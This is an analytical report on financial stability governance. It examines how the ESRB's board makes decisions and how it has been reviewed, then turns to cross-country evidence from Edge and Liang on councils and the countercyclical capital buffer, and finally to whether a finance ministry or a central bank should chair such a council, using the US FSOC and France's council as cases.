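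### How the board reaches a decision

Member authorities see a proposal well before their leaders vote on it. The Secretariat, which the ECB provides, drafts the proposal. Two working groups, one on risk analysis and one on policy tools, discuss the draft before the Advisory Technical Committee does. This committee has 63 members, nearly as many as the board. Under the European Parliament and Council's founding regulation, each EU country sends one person from its central bank and one from its supervisors, and the other members represent EU bodies.

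The Steering Committee is much smaller than the board, with 14 seats. It includes the chair and first vice-chair, four other national members elected by the board, and representatives of the main EU bodies. It prepares the board's meetings and reviews the documents for them, but it cannot adopt warnings or recommendations.

The board usually reaches consensus. If it votes, the regulation requires these majorities:

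| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed if all 37 vote | Votes needed if 25 attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | More than half of the voting members present | 19 | 13 |
| Adopt a recommendation | Two-thirds of votes cast | 25 | 17 |
| Publish a warning or recommendation | Two-thirds of votes cast | 25 | 17 |

The normal quorum is 25 voting members. If fewer attend, the chair can call an extraordinary meeting with a quorum of 13. Nine votes could then be enough to adopt a recommendation. Publishing it would still require a quorum of 25, and the board must first give the Council, which represents EU governments, enough notice to react.

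At a full meeting, it takes 13 votes to block a recommendation. The regulation itself does not require countries to abstain when the board votes on their own case, but the nine EU countries that the ESRB criticised over housing in 2019 could not have blocked the criticism on their own. But when a recommendation is addressed to every EU country, the recipients hold 27 of the 37 votes and can easily block or weaken it.

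These rules should make it easier for the board to be strict with a few countries, or with the Commission, than with all its national members at once. The 2021 recommendation on money market funds, which the Commission did not follow, fits this pattern.

The majorities required for votes probably matter less than the board's habit of seeking consensus. The ESRB's 2024 review argues that majority voting stops any single member from blocking a decision, but warns that the wish for consensus can reduce risk assessments to the "lowest common denominator". Because the board's proceedings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often members weaken a text so that everyone can accept it.

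### From the first review to the 2019 amendments

The original regulation made the ECB's president chair of the ESRB for only the first five years and left later arrangements to a review. The ESRB contributed to this review through a High-Level Group, which reported in March 2013. The group observed that there would eventually be a case for simplifying how the ESRB obtained data from the EU supervisory authorities, and the ESRB was still complaining about this 11 years later.

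The Commission followed with its own report in 2014, in which it judged the ESRB favourably overall but saw room to improve its governance and public profile. The Commission proposed amendments in September 2017, and the Parliament and Council adopted them in December 2019, more than six years after the High-Level Group reported. The ECB's president had continued to chair the board after the first five years ended.

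The amendments made this arrangement permanent. They also allowed the chair to delegate public appearances to the vice-chairs or the head of the Secretariat, though the chair must still attend the European Parliament's annual hearing on the ESRB in person. The first vice-chair must now come from the national voting members, and the board must consider the balance between countries inside and outside the ECB's system of bank supervision.

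The ECB's president chairs the ESRB, which gives it a well-known leader. This also makes it harder to tell whether a message comes from the ESRB or the ECB, as the 2024 review acknowledges. It creates a conflict of interest too, because the 2019 amendments allow the ESRB to address recommendations to the ECB as a bank supervisor. The chair would then preside over a debate about whether the chair's own institution was doing enough.

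The amendments also let a country give its vote to an authority other than the central bank if that authority leads on financial stability. They barred board members from holding a position in a national government, which keeps finance ministers off the board. They required the Commission to report by the end of 2024 on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needed another review, and to consider "possible alternative models".

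### The 2024 High-Level Group

The ESRB prepared for that report by setting up a second High-Level Group, whose four members all held senior positions at the ESRB or the ECB. Olli Rehn, governor of the Bank of Finland and the ESRB's first vice-chair, led the group. The others were ECB vice-president Luis de Guindos, technical committee chair Pablo Hernández de Cos, and Stephen Cecchetti, an economics professor and vice-chair of the scientific committee. The group surveyed the members of the technical committee and had help from ESRB staff.

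The group concluded that the ESRB was fulfilling its mandate and saw no reason to change its membership or operating methods. As insiders, the group's members knew how the board worked, but they were poorly placed to judge whether it should exist in its current form, because some of their colleagues would have lost their seats on a smaller board.

The group's analysis was more critical than its conclusion. The ESRB rates risks as systemic, elevated or severe, and the group found few material changes in these ratings between 2018 and mid-2024. It compared them with the colour-coded terrorist alert system that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, which had nearly twice as many changes and was at its highest level for only one month. The comparison is a little unfair because financial weaknesses change slowly, but the group also suspected that members kept ratings high for fear of missing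 a risk. The resulting long list of risks gave authorities little help in deciding which to address first.

To reduce these biases, the group suggested basing assessments more on agreed indicators and thresholds. It also wanted the ESRB to consult more people outside its membership, such as risk managers at financial firms, though it recognised that these people might play down risks to avoid regulation. Thresholds could help, but the same members would have to agree on them and could set them high enough to avoid awkward warnings.

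The group's most ambitious proposal was to stress-test the whole financial system. The EU supervisory authorities already test individual sectors, but separate tests can miss losses that spread between them. Suppose bond prices fall by 5% in one test, so a bank's €40bn of bonds drops to €38bn. Another test shows that investment funds would have to sell bonds to repay their investors. If those sales pushed prices down by another 3%, the bank would lose a further €1.1bn, which neither test would include. The ESRB could also work backwards from a given amount of damage to the size of shock that would cause it.

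These tests need detailed data. The ESRB has immediate access to some, including data on derivatives and securities holdings, but it must request other data case by case. To get data on a particular bank or insurer from an EU supervisory authority, it has to explain why that firm matters to the system. The authority can ask for further justification before handing over the data. The ESRB has always received what it asked for, but slowly. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and the banking turmoil of March 2023, it could not analyse how risks to banks' and insurers' assets interacted with risks to their funding.

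The group therefore asked for a change in the law to make the sharing automatic. It argued that a firm too small to matter on its own can still be dangerous if many similar firms have the same weakness, as the American bank failures of 2023 showed. This is a good objection to the current test, which requires the ESRB to know in advance which firms are important. But the group also wanted member institutions to have timely access to detailed data. Because there are 78 of these institutions, legislators would reasonably want strong safeguards for confidential information about individual firms.

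The group also proposed that the General Board appoint a Secretary General to head the Secretariat for a five-year term, renewable once, as is common at international standard-setting bodies. The ECB currently appoints the head after consulting the board. The change would bring regular turnover and make the head less dependent on the ECB. But a Secretary General who wanted a second term would need the support of governors whose countries the Secretariat assesses. A single longer term would avoid this problem.

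In June 2025 the General Board gave priority to risk assessment and to looking beyond banks. It decided to build a system-wide stress test by expanding an existing ECB model. Teams began carrying out these decisions towards the end of the year to March 2026, according to the ESRB's annual report. The board did not prioritise appointing a fixed-term Secretary General, which would require changes to two EU regulations.

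### Some 90 extra tasks

The ESRB reviewed its duties under other EU laws because the High-Level Group had raised doubts about them, and it published the review on 11 December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments*, 2025). The group had listed 47 provisions, but the ESRB counted more fully and found about 90 tasks. Staff scored each task from 1 to 4 by its importance for systemic risk, and the ESRB proposed ending or streamlining its role in about 30.

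One duty that could be simplified is working with the European Banking Authority on the scenarios that banks use in their recovery plans, for which the authority issued guidelines in 2014. The ESRB also suggested reviewing some national measures only when they exceed a certain size. It would keep its guidance on the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), which could require more work if the EU made the buffer more flexible.

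The savings would be small. The ESRB estimated that the legal changes would free about two full-time posts, in addition to almost one from changes it had already made to its own procedures. It cannot drop the tasks until legislators amend the laws that assign them.

The ESRB was also reluctant to give up some work that nobody had asked it to do. A law required a report by the end of 2021, prepared with the ESRB's cooperation, on the treatment of funds that hold euro area government bonds. Nearly four years after the deadline, nobody had requested the ESRB's input, but it still gave the task the highest score and proposed no change. The subject may well be important for financial stability, but the example suggests that an institution assessing its own duties will tend to keep the more prestigious ones.

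### The Commission's overdue report

As far as the published record shows, the Commission had not issued its report on the ESRB by late November 2026, almost two years after the legal deadline, or proposed a law to reorganise the board. The High-Level Group's report is therefore the main recent assessment of the ESRB's governance, although it was only meant to contribute to the Commission's review.

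The European Commission examined the wider system in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking*, a policy paper of 17 July 2026. A leaked Commission draft said that nobody had a complete view of how the banking rules fitted together, and named the ESRB among many bodies whose involvement created "significant coordination challenges". It credited the European Banking Authority with a central role in developing common rules, but said only that the ESRB had "accompanied" the introduction of national measures.

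According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *Commission Communication on the Competitiveness of the Banking Sector*, the final paper proposes action on overlaps between the rules for supervising individual banks, handling failing banks and protecting the whole financial system. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's senior official for financial services, expected the legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027. These proposals could affect the ESRB's work even if they don't change its board.

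### Would a smaller board work better?

The best argument for a large board is that its members have the information and powers that the ESRB lacks. A risk can start with funds in one country, spread to banks in another and require a new law in a third. A board that includes all the relevant authorities can trace the whole risk. Its recommendations may also have more legitimacy, because each country has a voice in decisions that affect it. A governor whose country has ignored a recommendation also has to face colleagues at the next meeting.

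The same closeness can also protect members, who have as much reason to go easy on one another as the officials who grade compliance do. It is harder to be candid in a room with dozens of institutions, even when the discussion is confidential. The high compliance rates are inconclusive, since the recommendations may have required little.

The evidence on how quickly the ESRB acts is mixed. It adopted a recommendation on risks in investment funds on 6 May 2020, within about two months of the market panic, so a large board can act quickly in an emergency. But it took seven months to issue a general warning about the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Agreeing on preventive measures is harder than agreeing in an emergency, because members have less reason to set aside their differences. Research across countries links councils with fewer agencies to more active policy, although the ESRB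 is unusual in covering so many countries.

One possible reform would let the Steering Committee adopt recommendations and use the full board for consultation. Its 14 members could decide faster and speak more freely. But more than 20 countries would have no national member on the committee at any given time, and their governments might take its criticism less seriously.

Changing the balance of votes may be more promising than cutting the number of members. The three leaders of the scientific committee hold 8% of the ESRB's votes, whereas external members hold five of the FPC's 12 votes, or 42%. Adding independent experts with votes would make it harder for national authorities to shield one another, while letting every country keep its seat. The ESRB could also let the Secretariat publish its own risk assessment before the members negotiate theirs, so that outsiders could see what the board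 had changed.

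## Do stronger councils tighten policy? Evidence from 58 countries

Comparing FSOC, the FPC and the ESRB cannot isolate the effect of council design, because the US, the UK and the EU differ in many other ways. Rochelle Edge, an economist at the Federal Reserve, and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution, compared 58 countries instead. They found that countries with stronger councils were more likely to use the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB). But the evidence is thin, because only 14 countries had used the buffer by May 2019 and strong councils made no detectable difference to two other bank capital requirements.

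### Many councils, few powers

Edge and Liang (2017), in *New Financial Stability Governance and Central Banks*, used official websites, financial stability reports and IMF assessments to find out who could act in each country. Their sample has 28 advanced economies and 30 emerging or developing ones. It treats each euro area country separately and covers only national arrangements, so it excludes the ESRB.

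In 2016, 41 of the 58 countries had a council made up of several agencies, 30 of them created in 2009 or later. Another 15 relied on a single agency, almost always the central bank. Finland and Israel had only informal meetings between staff.

Only 11 of the 41 councils could issue comply-or-explain recommendations or had stronger powers. Two of the 11, the FPC and France's High Council for Financial Stability, could set policy directly. The other 30 could at most give opinions, warnings or recommendations that required no response. Existing bank supervisors usually kept the policy tools. Among the 53 countries with an authority for the CCyB, the council set it in two and the central bank in 31.

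The ESRB may have contributed to the growth in the number of councils. Countries formed 18 councils from 2013 onwards, 12 of them in the EU, and Edge and Liang suggest a link with the ESRB's 2012 recommendations on national arrangements.

By 2017 the number of councils had risen to 47, but few of the new ones were strong. Edge and Liang (2019), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, concluded that only a quarter of councils had both good procedures and good tools, and that about half of the countries had no body able to take or direct action. In their view, governments had cared more about political legitimacy than about the ability to act, and had given finance ministries a prominent role while avoiding giving more power to central banks that already supervised banks and set interest rates independently.

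Edge and Liang later linked this reading to two theories of why politicians delegate. The first is that politicians may hand a technical job to experts who will do it better, in which case they should also give the experts the tools. The second, which Lombardi and Moschella argued in 2017, is that politicians may set up a new body to show angry voters that they are fixing past mistakes, which the body can do without powers. Edge and Liang think the strongest councils fit the first theory and most others fit the second.

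Edge and Liang inferred these motives from the councils' design, but governments can create weak councils for other reasons. As Edge and Liang acknowledge, governments were building on existing laws and did not yet know how well the new tools worked. Some may also have thought that elected politicians should decide who can get a mortgage.

Some of Edge and Liang's proposed remedies would leave tools with the member agencies, such as giving each agency its own responsibility for financial stability and having agencies state in advance what would lead them to use a tool. They also wanted an automatic procedure for councils to request new tools from the government. The FPC can already recommend new tools to the Treasury, but getting them can be slow. After it asked for mortgage powers in autumn 2014, it waited about six months for those covering owner-occupiers and more than two years for those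 covering buy-to-let.

### How they tested the councils

The CCyB suits this test because its only purpose is macroprudential and authorities must reconsider it regularly. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, recorded whether each of 54 countries had a CCyB rate above zero in each year from 2015 to 2019. They left out three countries that had no framework for using the buffer and one that lacked economic data.

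They measured each council's strength with four yes-or-no questions:

- Did legislation create it?
- Does it have a designated chair?
- Does it take votes?
- Does it have good tools, meaning direct control of a requirement, comply-or-explain powers or a formal role in recommending the CCyB rate?

A statistical method called cluster analysis then grouped councils with similar answers. The 13 councils in the strongest group have all four features. Another eight have everything except tools, and 13 have a legal basis and a chair but do not vote. The 13 weakest are mostly informal, and few vote or have tools.

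FSOC also has all four features, including comply-or-explain powers under section 120, but it has never issued a final recommendation under that section. The groups therefore reflect a council's formal powers, which may be a weak indicator of how willing it is to use them.

Edge and Liang used a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. To separate the council's effect from that of economic conditions, they controlled for credit growth in each of the previous two years, economic growth, inflation, and, for countries that had a banking crisis in 2007 or 2008, government spending on bank rescues.

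| Council | Countries | Had used the CCyB by May 2019 | Estimated probability of use | Probability with faster credit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 13 | 7 | 21% | 50% |
| In between | 21 | 2 | 15% | 21% |
| Weakest | 13 | 2 | 7% | 18% |
| None | 11 | 3 | 17% | 38% |

The estimated probabilities apply to a country that is average in every other respect. For the strongest group, they are lower than the simple counts, partly because they cover all five years and few countries used the buffer in the early years.

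A country with one of the strongest councils was three times as likely to use the buffer as a country with one of the weakest, but only slightly more likely than a country with no council (21% versus 17%). Creating a weak council may be worse than leaving the job to one agency. Edge and Liang point out that an agency that could have acted alone may now have to wait while a committee deliberates.

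An earlier version of the work, Edge and Liang's *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer* (2020), had slightly different numbers. It used data to 2018, when 13 countries had used the buffer, and found that the strongest councils made its use about twice as likely. The resulting journal article, Edge and Liang's *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), also reports that countries with stronger councils were more likely to raise the buffer.

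### How large the effect is

The model's coefficient for having one of the strongest councils is 6.54 in log-odds, almost the same as the effect of credit growing one standard deviation (8.13 percentage points) faster for two years in a row. The coefficients for credit growth are 47.4 for the most recent year and 31.9 for the year before, so the faster growth raises the log-odds by 0.0813 × (47.4 + 31.9), or about 6.45.

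Suppose country A has one of the strongest councils and its credit is growing by a little over 1% a year, the average in the sample. Country B has a middling council, but its credit has grown by more than 9% a year for two years. In the model, both countries have a 21% chance of using the buffer, so B needs something like a credit boom to be as likely to act as A is in ordinary conditions.

Edge and Liang also conclude that strong councils respond more to credit growth. In the table, faster growth adds 29 percentage points to the probability for the strongest councils and only 11 for the weakest. This gap is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the equation has no term that would let credit growth matter more in countries with strong councils. In a logit model, the same increase in credit growth usually adds more points to a probability of 21% than to one of 7%. Both probabilities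 rise to about two and a half times their starting level.

The credit-to-GDP gap, the indicator that international guidance recommends for setting the buffer, did not help predict its use. The average gap was −7.9% in countries that used the buffer and −6.3% in those that did not. Authorities that followed this indicator mechanically would mostly have left the rate at zero. Many authorities, like the FPC in 2014, therefore chose not to follow it mechanically.

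### Fewer agencies, and who sets the rate

The number of agencies on a council seems to matter at least as much as its powers. According to Edge and Liang, a country with one of the strongest councils had a 50% chance of using the buffer if the council had two member agencies, but only 12% if it had five. For the weakest councils, the chances were 18% and 3%. Countries with a strong five-agency council were less likely to use the buffer than countries with no council.

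Larger councils may use the buffer less because more agencies find it harder to agree. Another possibility is that countries with complicated financial systems need more agencies and also have less reason to use the buffer, since tougher rules for banks can push lending to firms that the rules do not cover. Edge and Liang checked this by adding a measure of how developed each country's financial markets were, and the effect of council size remained. The abstract of the 2022 article does not list this effect among the main findings, so it may deserve less weight than the result on strength.

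These estimates apply reasonably well to the FPC, whose voting officials come from two institutions, and to FSOC, whose voting officials come from nine agencies. The study is a poor guide to the ESRB, whose board has 37 votes, because the largest national council in the sample has nine agencies.

Countries were most likely to use the buffer when the council or the finance ministry set the rate, or when the council formally advised on it. The probability was about 50% in those countries and 7% in other countries with a council. In a version of the model that separated out central banks, it was 45% where the council or ministry had one of these roles and 18% where the central bank did. It made little difference whether the central bank or a separate bank regulator set the rate.

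Edge and Liang suggest that a new decision-maker has to build a process for assessing systemic risk and then answer for each decision, while a bank regulator can treat the buffer as part of its ordinary work. This explanation is plausible, and the FPC's quarterly decisions are a good example, but the study does not test it directly. A government that planned to use the buffer may also have been more likely to keep control of it or give it to a council.

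The underlying numbers are very small. The council or the government set the rate in six countries, four of which had used it (Denmark, France, Norway and the UK). Central banks set it in 34 countries, six of which had used it, and separate regulators set it in 15, four of which had. If two countries in the first group had decided differently, much of the contrast would disappear.

### How far the result can be trusted

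Only 14 countries used the buffer, so a few cases can change the result. To test this, Edge and Liang stopped counting the UK and France as strong, because the councils in those countries set the rate directly. The coefficient fell from 6.54 to 4.65 and lost statistical significance by the usual standards. They also ran the model on 2019 alone, to avoid counting the same country five times. The effect was still positive, but significant only at the loosest common threshold. The 270 yearly observations make the study look larger than it is, because most countries kept the rate at zero throughout.

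The measure of policy is also rough. Any rate above zero counts as use of the buffer, so Germany's planned 0.25%, which banks never had to meet, counts as much as Sweden's 2.5%. For the UK, Edge and Liang left out the FPC's increase of March 2016 and the cut that followed the Brexit referendum, but counted its increase in 2017. The FPC made that increase because it judged risks to be at a standard level, not because it saw a boom, so the UK would have counted as a user even if its council had been slow to react to rising risks.

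A more basic problem is that countries choose their own institutions. A government frightened by a severe banking crisis might create a strong council and also want banks to hold extra capital. The council would then appear to cause a policy that the government wanted anyway. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of the crisis, using either government spending on bank rescues or the peak share of bad loans. The effect of strong councils remained with either measure.

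They also estimated two equations together, one for having a strong council and another for using the buffer. The effect held again, but this check is limited because none of the factors in the first equation, such as income per person or the cost of the crisis, reliably predicted which countries had strong councils. The method therefore had little information to separate the council's effect from the effect of whatever led the country to create it.

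The countries with the strongest councils and those with the weakest both have relatively high incomes, strong legal systems and large financial sectors, so differences in wealth or general competence probably do not explain why one group used the buffer more. The two groups could still differ in their attitudes to regulation in ways that no available measure captures.

Other research suggests that institutions respond to conditions as well as shaping them. According to Edge and Liang, Lombardi and Siklos found that countries with more capacity for macroprudential policy also had faster credit growth, and concluded that these countries had built the capacity to deal with a credit problem. In a study of 31 countries, Masciandaro and Volpicella found that central banks tended to get a larger role if they already supervised banks and a smaller one if they were politically independent.

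Even a convincing effect would not show that strong councils make better decisions. Edge and Liang say they do not judge whether the countries that raised the buffer were right to do so. A country that left it at zero may have been reluctant to act, or its permanent capital requirements may already have been high.

### Other capital rules and mortgage limits

If strong councils make governments more active in general, they should affect other tools too. Edge and Liang therefore examined the extra capital that large banks must hold because their failure would damage the whole system. Thirty of 52 countries set the minimum surcharge at 1% of risk-weighted assets or more. Countries with strong councils were no more likely to do so than others, although smaller councils were again associated with tougher policy.

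The capital conservation buffer is a fixed requirement of 2.5% that countries had to start phasing in by 2016. Eighteen countries in the sample started early, and again neither the strength nor the size of a country's council helped predict which ones.

Edge and Liang's explanation is that bank regulators decide on these requirements once, largely by following international rules, whereas the CCyB leaves more to judgement and requires repeated decisions, which would give a council more chances to influence the outcome. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them. It also narrows the claim considerably, because it implies that a strong council helps mainly with discretionary decisions made regularly, and less with structural requirements that stay in place for years.

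The study does not cover mortgage limits, because countries also use them to protect consumers. Edge and Liang think such limits would require even stronger councils, since they restrict borrowers directly. The UK adopted its loan-to-income limit quickly in 2014, but governments without a powerful council have adopted mortgage limits too. Sweden, whose council was not in the strongest group, has limited mortgages relative to home values since 2010.

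Researchers have studied the effects of the tools more extensively. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven examined 12 tools in 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that countries rarely adjusted most of them as conditions changed, though limits on loans relative to property value were among the exceptions. Akinci and Olmstead-Rumsey found that measures aimed at mortgages slowed growth in both lending and house prices. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements linked greater use of macroprudential policy to stronger and steadier economic growth.

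Together, these findings don't establish that strong councils make economies more stable, because the best evidence that the tools work concerns mortgages, while the evidence on councils concerns the CCyB. No study in this literature has shown that countries with stronger councils have milder crises.

### Do central banks act faster?

An earlier IMF study appears to contradict Edge and Liang. Lim and colleagues (2013) compared 39 countries and found that authorities responded more quickly to rising credit when the central bank was in charge or led the council. Edge and Liang found no such advantage for central banks, and found that the buffer was used most where a council or ministry set it.

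The two studies measured different things. Lim and colleagues measured how quickly countries adjusted a range of tools, and 27 of their 39 countries were emerging or developing economies. Their information on institutions came from around 2010, before most councils existed. Edge and Liang included more rich countries and examined a single new tool. A central bank might change a familiar rule quickly but be slow to start using a buffer it had never set before.

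Edge and Liang's results on this question also changed between drafts. In the earlier version, a central bank acting alone was more likely to use the buffer than one on a council. In the January 2020 version, the difference was small, at 17% for a central bank acting alone and 13% for one on a council. Both drafts suggest that sharing responsibility makes action a little less likely, which agrees with the result on the number of agencies.

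Studies of whether banks are safer when the central bank supervises them also have mixed results, according to Edge and Liang's review. Goodhart and Schoenmaker examined 104 bank failures in 24 countries during the 1980s and early 1990s, and found fewer failures in countries where the central bank supervised banks. Merrouche and Nier found a smaller build-up of risky funding before 2008 in countries where the central bank had full control of supervision. Koetter, Roszbach and Spagnolo found no relationship between central bank supervision and bad loans in 44 countries. All three studies concern banks, so they provide little evidence on whether central banks would be better at handling risks from funds or insurers.

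### A buffer for normal times

Much of this evidence may now be out of date, because more countries keep the CCyB above zero even when risks look ordinary, aiming for what is called a positive neutral rate. When Edge and Liang were writing, most countries other than the UK expected to keep the buffer at zero in normal times. By 2024 the Netherlands and Sweden also had neutral rates of 2%, while Ireland's was 1.5% and Australia's was 1%.

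The main reason is that officials find it hard to recognise a boom in time. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital Review* (2022) includes a proposal from November 2019 for a 1.5% "early-set" buffer, which would be in place before anyone had to identify the stage of the cycle. The pandemic strengthened the argument, because it was a severe shock unrelated to a credit boom, and many countries had no buffer to release. In October 2022 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for bank capital, supported positive neutral rates but left the choice to each country.

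One objection is that banks have to hold more capital in ordinary years, which could make loans more expensive. A regulator can offset this by lowering another requirement, as the PRA did when the FPC raised its neutral rate to 2%. ECB economists Behn, Forletta and Reghezza found in 2024 that raising euro area buffers after the pandemic had no clear effect on lending. But banks were unusually profitable in those years, so the same increases might reduce lending at another time.

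A positive neutral rate may help countries with weak councils the most, because it leaves banks with some buffer even if officials hesitate in a boom. Edge and Liang put Ireland's council in their weakest group and Sweden's in the middle, yet both countries adopted high neutral rates. Ireland's central bank and Sweden's financial regulator made those decisions.

In countries with a positive neutral rate, a buffer rate above zero no longer shows that an authority has responded to rising risks, so repeating the 2020 study with newer data would not test the same thing. A better test would measure how far countries raise the rate above neutral in a boom and how quickly they cut it when a shock arrives. Even if building the buffer becomes routine, releasing it still takes judgement, and New Zealand's proposal therefore called for safeguards against releasing it at the wrong time. Officials also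 have to decide when to rebuild the buffer. The FPC did so in December 2021, after cutting the UK rate to zero 21 months earlier.

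## Who should chair: finance ministry or central bank

The finance minister chairs the council in the United States and France, while a central banker chairs the FPC and the ESRB. International guidance tends to favour central banks as chair, although the 58-country study found that countries used the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) most where a council or finance ministry had a say in the rate. In these four bodies, the chair seems to affect which risks the council studies more than whether its conclusions bind firms.

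### The case for each

Supporters of a ministerial chair argue that someone who answers to voters should make, or at least share responsibility for, decisions such as mortgage limits, which affect who can buy a home. A finance ministry also has money at stake, because it usually pays when a government rescues a bank.

A minister may also find it easier to bring separate agencies together. Congress put no single agency in charge of systemic risk and meant the regulators to be equals, so the Congressional Research Service considers the Treasury Secretary arguably the best placed to lead FSOC. Timothy Geithner used that position in 2012 to press the council to act on money market funds after the SEC had failed to.

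A finance minister is also better placed than a central banker to get legislation passed, though how much better depends on the country. A British Chancellor can usually get a new power through Parliament. FSOC's chair has no such control over Congress. Congress has not acted on any of the council's recommendations, including its repeated calls to reform the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

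The case for a central bank chair rests on expertise and distance from elections. Central banks already analyse markets and often supervise banks. A minister who tightens mortgage rules before an election takes the political blame, while a successor gets the benefit. The Governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term and does not stand for election.

In December 2011, the ESRB recommended that EU countries give the central bank a leading role in macroprudential policy and keep the macroprudential authority independent of politicians and the financial industry. Central bank governors hold most of the ESRB's votes, so they were recommending a bigger role for their own institutions. The IMF's 2014 staff guidance also recommends an important role for central banks. It describes finance ministries as useful members of councils, partly because they can help to change laws, but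 warns that a dominant ministry could delay action in good times.

Having a central bank as chair also has drawbacks. The central bank may be slow to admit that its own supervisors missed a problem, and its knowledge of banks is less useful when the risk comes from insurers or funds. Chairing the council also gives an unelected institution influence over who can borrow, on top of its power over interest rates.

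### FSOC's priorities under three Treasury Secretaries

FSOC's work on climate change shows how far its agenda depends on the chair. In 2019 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly told Congress that he did not see climate change as part of the council's job. His successor, Janet Yellen, made it a major focus. FSOC published a report with policy recommendations in 2021, coordinated its members' work on the subject and set up two climate committees. In September 2025, under Scott Bessent, it disbanded both, reportedly to concentrate on core financial stability issues.

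| Treasury Secretary | Climate risk | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Mnuchin | Not part of FSOC's job | FSOC and its research office shrank |
| Janet Yellen | Major focus, with two committees | Both grew |
| Scott Bessent | Both committees disbanded | Large staff cut planned at the research office |

People disagree about whether climate change threatens financial stability, and a new government is entitled to its own view. But a slow-moving risk is hard to study if the work stops and restarts with each administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that FSOC has consistently highlighted other risks, such as cybersecurity, so the chair's influence seems to matter most for risks that divide the parties.

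Staffing and budgets have followed a similar cycle. In the 2024 fiscal year the Office of Financial Research (OFR) had the equivalent of 162 full-time employees and a budget of $119m, compared with 36 employees and $11m for FSOC. The OFR's budget that year was about twice its 2019 level, before adjusting for inflation. The Treasury then proposed cutting the office from 196 employees in 2025 to 72 in 2026, a reduction of 63%, although spending would fall by only 23%. FSOC's budget for 2027 is $9.3m, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*.

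Congress tried to give the Office of Financial Research some protection from the Treasury. Its director has a six-year term, and a levy on the largest banking groups funds it instead of an annual vote in Congress. But the President can remove the director without giving a reason. No director has completed a full term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022. The levy mainly protects the office from Congress, because the director sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary.

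That protection also matters. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have capped the levy at about $16m a year, when FSOC and the OFR together expected to spend $136m. The Senate left it out, and it did not become law.

Other bodies could replace much of the OFR's research, since the Federal Reserve and academics publish similar work, but its data would be harder to replace. The office collects data on short-term loans that two firms arrange directly with each other, using securities as collateral. If it closed, another agency would need the legal authority and the will to collect the same data. Shrinking the office could also make it harder for FSOC to use its power to designate companies, even though the law leaves that power intact.

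### Growth and economic security

Besides changing the list of risks, Bessent tied financial stability to growth. In his letter opening the Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2025 annual report, he argued that when incomes rise, debts shrink relative to earnings, borrowers repay more reliably and tax revenue strengthens the public finances. He complained that regulators generally examine the cost of each new rule separately and rarely consider the combined burden.

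Bessent's second addition was economic security, broadly the ability to produce or obtain what the country needs to maintain its standard of living and protect its core values. He wanted financial regulation to encourage lending to "strategic sectors". The ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025) reported that the council also set up working groups on markets, households and artificial intelligence. The markets group has to look for weaknesses and for regulation that imposes undue costs. The AI group looks for risks and for rules that get in the way of responsible adoption.

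The point about combined costs is sound, because several rules can each pass a cost-benefit test and still do more harm than good together. The link between growth and stability is less reliable, because loans tend to perform best late in a credit boom, when a council most needs to be cautious. If FSOC counted the growth lost to regulation but not to crises, it would favour loosening at the worst time. Steering credit to strategic sectors could also leave many lenders exposed to the same few industries.

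Before Bessent's letter, a law review article quoted by the Congressional Research Service had argued more broadly that flaws in FSOC's structure left it "vulnerable to political cycles" and made it a partisan player. The Congressional Research Service itself is more cautious. It says that a shared agenda helps if the Treasury Secretary chooses the right policies and does harm if not, and that regulators with more varied views might notice threats that a united council misses.

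The council showed little sign of disagreement over the new approach. The voting members approved the annual report, and nine of them, including Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, signed a statement that the report's recommendations should be fully addressed. Bessent alone signed his letter, so the other members may not have agreed with everything in it.

### France's minister-led council

The finance minister chairs France's High Council for Financial Stability (Haut Conseil de stabilité financière), yet the council has imposed binding limits. Its seven other members include the governor of the Banque de France, the heads of other financial authorities and three outside experts. A 2013 law lets it set capital requirements and lending conditions, but only if the governor proposes them.

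The council has used these powers several times. In 2018 it capped the largest French banks' exposure to any one large, highly indebted French company at 5% of each bank's eligible capital. It also raised the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) before the pandemic and again afterwards.

France's financial stability council first issued its mortgage limits as a recommendation in December 2019, six months after the ESRB had warned France about its housing market. The council revised the limits before making them compulsory.

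| | December 2019 | January 2021 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Recommendation | Recommendation | Binding from January 2022 |
| Maximum debt payments | 33% of income | 35% of income | 35% of income |
| Normal maximum term | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| New loans that may exceed the limits | 15% | 20% | 20% |

France's council took just over two years to turn its recommendation into a binding rule, compared with about three months for the UK's loan-to-income (LTI) limit. It also loosened two of the figures during that time, which made the rule easier for banks to accept. Still, France did adopt binding limits on borrowers, which Germany never introduced. The ESRB later judged housing measures sufficient in eight countries, including France.

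The dispute over loosening came when interest rates rose. A limit on debt payments becomes stricter as rates rise, unlike the UK limit, which depends on the size of the loan. A French household with an income of €4,000 a month can spend €1,400 of it on debt payments. Over 25 years, that would repay a loan of about €371,000 at 1% interest but only €265,000 at 4%, ignoring insurance. The household can therefore borrow 29% less, even though the council has not changed the rule.

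In 2023 mortgage brokers and some members of parliament blamed the limits for a sharp fall in lending. Finance minister Bruno Le Maire wanted to ease them, but Governor François Villeroy de Galhau resisted, arguing that higher interest rates were the main cause and that the limits protected households from excessive debt. The council made minor changes that year, such as giving banks more freedom over which borrowers received exceptions, but kept the 35% and 25-year limits. A bill to loosen the rules and give parliament a role in the council failed in 2024.

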